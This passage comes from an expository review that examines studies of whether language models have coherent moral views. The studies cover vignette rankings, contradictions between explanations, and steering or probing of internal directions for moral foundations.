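GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek barely changed their rankings in these blocks, whereas the other three models almost reversed theirs. When two principles swap places in a ranking, the model has favoured the same position in the pair both times, so those three may just have a strong tendency to choose by position. But that tendency produces a tidy ranking only if the pairs happen to list the principles in a consistent order.

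The reversed rankings also look odd. In the most serious block with the acts swapped, Grok rated an ambassador's joke about stupid Americans as the worst act and a man who stops his wife from leaving home as the least bad, with at least 90% probability on every pair. The ranking would be sensible in reverse, so the program that recorded the answers may have failed to match them to the swapped vignettes for some models. This is a guess, but the raw probabilities, which the researchers have released, should settle it. Until somebody checks them, the nearly complete reversals are weak evidence that these models lack a moral outlook.

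Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a loose ranking, and all four put physical care first and loyalty last. The researchers call this an artefact of averaging. They have a point about mixtures, because averaging opposite preferences pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a set of choices all close to 0.5 always fits some mixture. But they also write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, which is wrong for GPT-5.2. Its averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth block, in both orders.

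The averaged ranking may reflect the seriousness of the particular acts rather than a view about principles. Human raters found the physical care violations more serious than the loyalty violations in every block. Ranking the seven principles by their average human ratings gives the same order as GPT-5.2's averaged ranking on 18 of 21 pairs. A model that judged each act by its seriousness, with no view on whether care outranks loyalty, would produce much the same list. This is also why Wasson and colleagues accept that a ranking may reasonably change from block to block, as the acts do, but not when the same two acts swap places.

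### What counts as a contradiction?

Another way to look for incoherence is to compare a model's explanations. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, wrote four scenarios, including one about a woman with dementia who asks every morning for her dead husband. For each scenario they wrote nine prompts, three each in the style of deontology, utilitarianism and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express). They gave the 36 prompts to three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. Gemini and human annotators then translated the answers into logical formulas, and the researchers looked for conflicts between answers for the same scenario and ethical tradition.

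Their abstract reports contradiction rates of up to 78%. The 78% comes from the dementia scenario with deontological prompts, where 7 of 9 pairs of answers conflicted. Across the whole study, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted.

Even 18% may be too high, because the method counts some pairs of answers as conflicting when a sensible person could give both. In the published dementia example, Llama 3.1 8B writes in one answer that the right choice depends on motives and consequences, and in the other that it depends on weighing honesty against the need to protect the mother from harm. Nokhiz and colleagues classify these answers as inconsistent because the two conditions do not mean the same thing, but both answers favour comforting her, with reservations. The prompts also differ in more than style, since one is about whether it is right to lie to her and another is about whether it is right to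 tell her the truth.

The study does find some real tension between answers. Llama's response to one prompt about library funding was that sharing money with small branches was the morally correct decision. Its response to another was that favouring busy branches could be justified. But the first prompt included the claim that small branches would benefit most, and the second included the claim that busy branches would break down. A utilitarian who believed each claim in turn would also change her answer. To distinguish this kind of change from incoherence, researchers would have to keep the facts the same and change only the wording.

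### From one consistent task to another

Suppose a model always ranks care above fairness and fairness above loyalty when it compares two vignettes, but always ranks them in the reverse order on a questionnaire. It passes every test of transitivity on both, even though its two rankings correlate at −1. A model could also pass by always calling the act with the longer description worse, which would produce a perfectly transitive ranking with no moral content.

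Consistency within a task is more like reliability. Two tests are unlikely to agree without it, because the second has no settled ranking to match, but even with it their results may agree, conflict or be unrelated. Consistency reveals even less about whether tests rank the models in the same order. Four of the models in the vignette study put physical care first on average, for example, but this doesn't show which of the four gives it the most weight.

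### Looking inside the models

Researchers can also check whether a model uses the same internal processes in two tests. As a model reads, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A *direction* is a pattern in those numbers that researchers can look for or strengthen.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied seven open models, each before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. They collected about 200 short scenarios per foundation, starting from the moral foundations vignettes and adding new ones. They computed a direction for each foundation. For loyalty, for example, they subtracted the average activations for other scenarios from the average for loyalty scenarios. They then added each direction, in varying amounts, to a model's activations while the model answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations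 of model and foundation, adding more of a foundation's direction raised its score almost linearly, and subtracting the direction lowered the score.

This is the most direct link between two moral tests in any of the studies described here, and the kind of evidence Borsboom and his colleagues wanted. Directions that the researchers found with vignettes cause changes in the model's questionnaire answers. The 68 successes make the result look somewhat stronger than it is, because the researchers used the layer that responded best in each case. A direction that made the model agree with everything would also succeed, so the case for a separate loyalty attribute depends on the loyalty direction changing loyalty scores more than care scores.

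The directions also worked on ordinary text, though not strongly. In all seven models before assistant training, they separated Reddit posts about each foundation from posts about social conventions better than chance. In the weakest cases, using the direction to choose between two posts would give the right answer only a little more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *BACH-V* (2026), Zhang, Kang and colleagues tested the link between abstract values and concrete cases in six smaller open models. They trained probes, simple formulas that estimate a value's strength from a model's activations, on abstract descriptions of ten values, including moral ones such as integrity and equality and non-moral ones such as curiosity and rest. The probes then detected the same values in stories about particular events and explanations of particular decisions. In all six models, a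 probe scored higher on texts about its own value than on texts about the others.

This makes it less likely that models fail to connect an abstract value with its instances, which matters when judging whether they are hypocritical. But a model can recognise that a story is about patriotism without being patriotic, just as a historian can identify the patriotic acts in a war memoir and disapprove of them.

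When Zhang and colleagues strengthened a value's direction, the models' judgements about events and their choices between actions shifted, but their judgements of whether an abstract description was about the value did not. The researchers suggest that abstract values act as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the abstract descriptions were too obvious for the judgements to change, since a description of curiosity is plainly about curiosity. By contrast, the researchers kept only concrete events for which the model's initial judgement was uncertain.

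Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, asked whether the parts of a model that seem to handle moral judgement are specific to morality. In each of 14 open models, they used 73 pairs of moral phrases, with 32 descriptive pairs for comparison, to find ten attention heads (components that carry information from earlier words to later ones) that seemed to handle moral judgement. They then tested those heads on new pairs they wrote, in which the phrases differ in one respect, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Some of the new pairs differed morally, and others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. Five people who didn't know the purpose of the study checked this classification.

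Those heads contributed about as much to judgements of rude remarks and risky shortcuts as to moral judgements. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other normative pairs, was 1.00 when the prompt contained the word "morally" (interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 when it didn't. The heads do matter for moral judgement. On 400 scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, removing them erased 37% to 39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable acts, while removing ten random heads erased 1% to 3%. The models can also distinguish the kinds of norm. When asked which kind a phrase involved, they favoured the annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time, but this information had only a small effect on the moral verdict.

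### Do shared features make agreement more likely?

They do, compared with a model in which every test relies on separate machinery. But agreement across models also requires that the feature affect each test to a similar degree in every model. In this invented example, one internal feature is the only cause of both scores:

| | Strength of the feature | Effect on questionnaire | Effect on vignettes | Questionnaire score | Vignette score |
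|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Model B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Strengthening the feature in either model would raise both of its scores, yet model B ranks higher on the questionnaire and model A on the vignettes. Real models may well differ in this way. Yu and colleagues found that the effect of their directions on MFQ-2 answers rose from 0.13 to 2.62 on their scale after Mistral 7B's assistant training, while similar training weakened the effect in all four Qwen models.

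Tests can also agree too much when a model uses the same components for different judgments. If the same heads evaluate cruelty, rudeness and bad reasoning, a model in which those heads have a stronger effect may judge everything more harshly. This would create the same kind of false agreement between tests as a shared answer format does.

### Agreement without reasons

Even agreement that remained after all these checks might come from associations between texts. People who write that loyalty is a virtue also tend to write harshly about traitors. A model that had learned which sentences go together could give matching answers to the MFQ and the vignettes without any reasoning about why betrayal is wrong. The word "morally" alone might trigger some of these associations, since Liga and colleagues found that most of the internal features that seemed to mark moral content responded mainly to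 that word.

Wasson and colleagues distinguish moral performance, giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, giving those answers because of the relevant moral considerations. Competence in this sense requires a consistent ranking, but a process with no moral content could also produce one. A better test is to change the fact that makes an act wrong and keep everything else the same. For example, one of the fairness vignettes describes a student copying a classmate's answers in an exam. If the teacher had told the class to work in pairs, a judge who responds to reasons should stop objecting. A model that has only linked copying and exams with wrongdoing may still condemn the student.

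If judgements count as moral views only when they rest on reasons, some human judgements would not count either. Haidt argues that most moral judgements are quick intuitions and that the reasons come afterwards. People also learn many of their moral associations from what others say. Some of the human scores that researchers use for comparison would therefore not measure moral views by this standard.

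Agreement between tests, whatever its cause, could help somebody choosing a chatbot for advice to predict what it will say. Learned associations give good predictions as long as new cases resemble the texts the associations came from. They are most likely to fail in unusual cases, such as when an act sounds like betrayal but everyone concerned has agreed to it.
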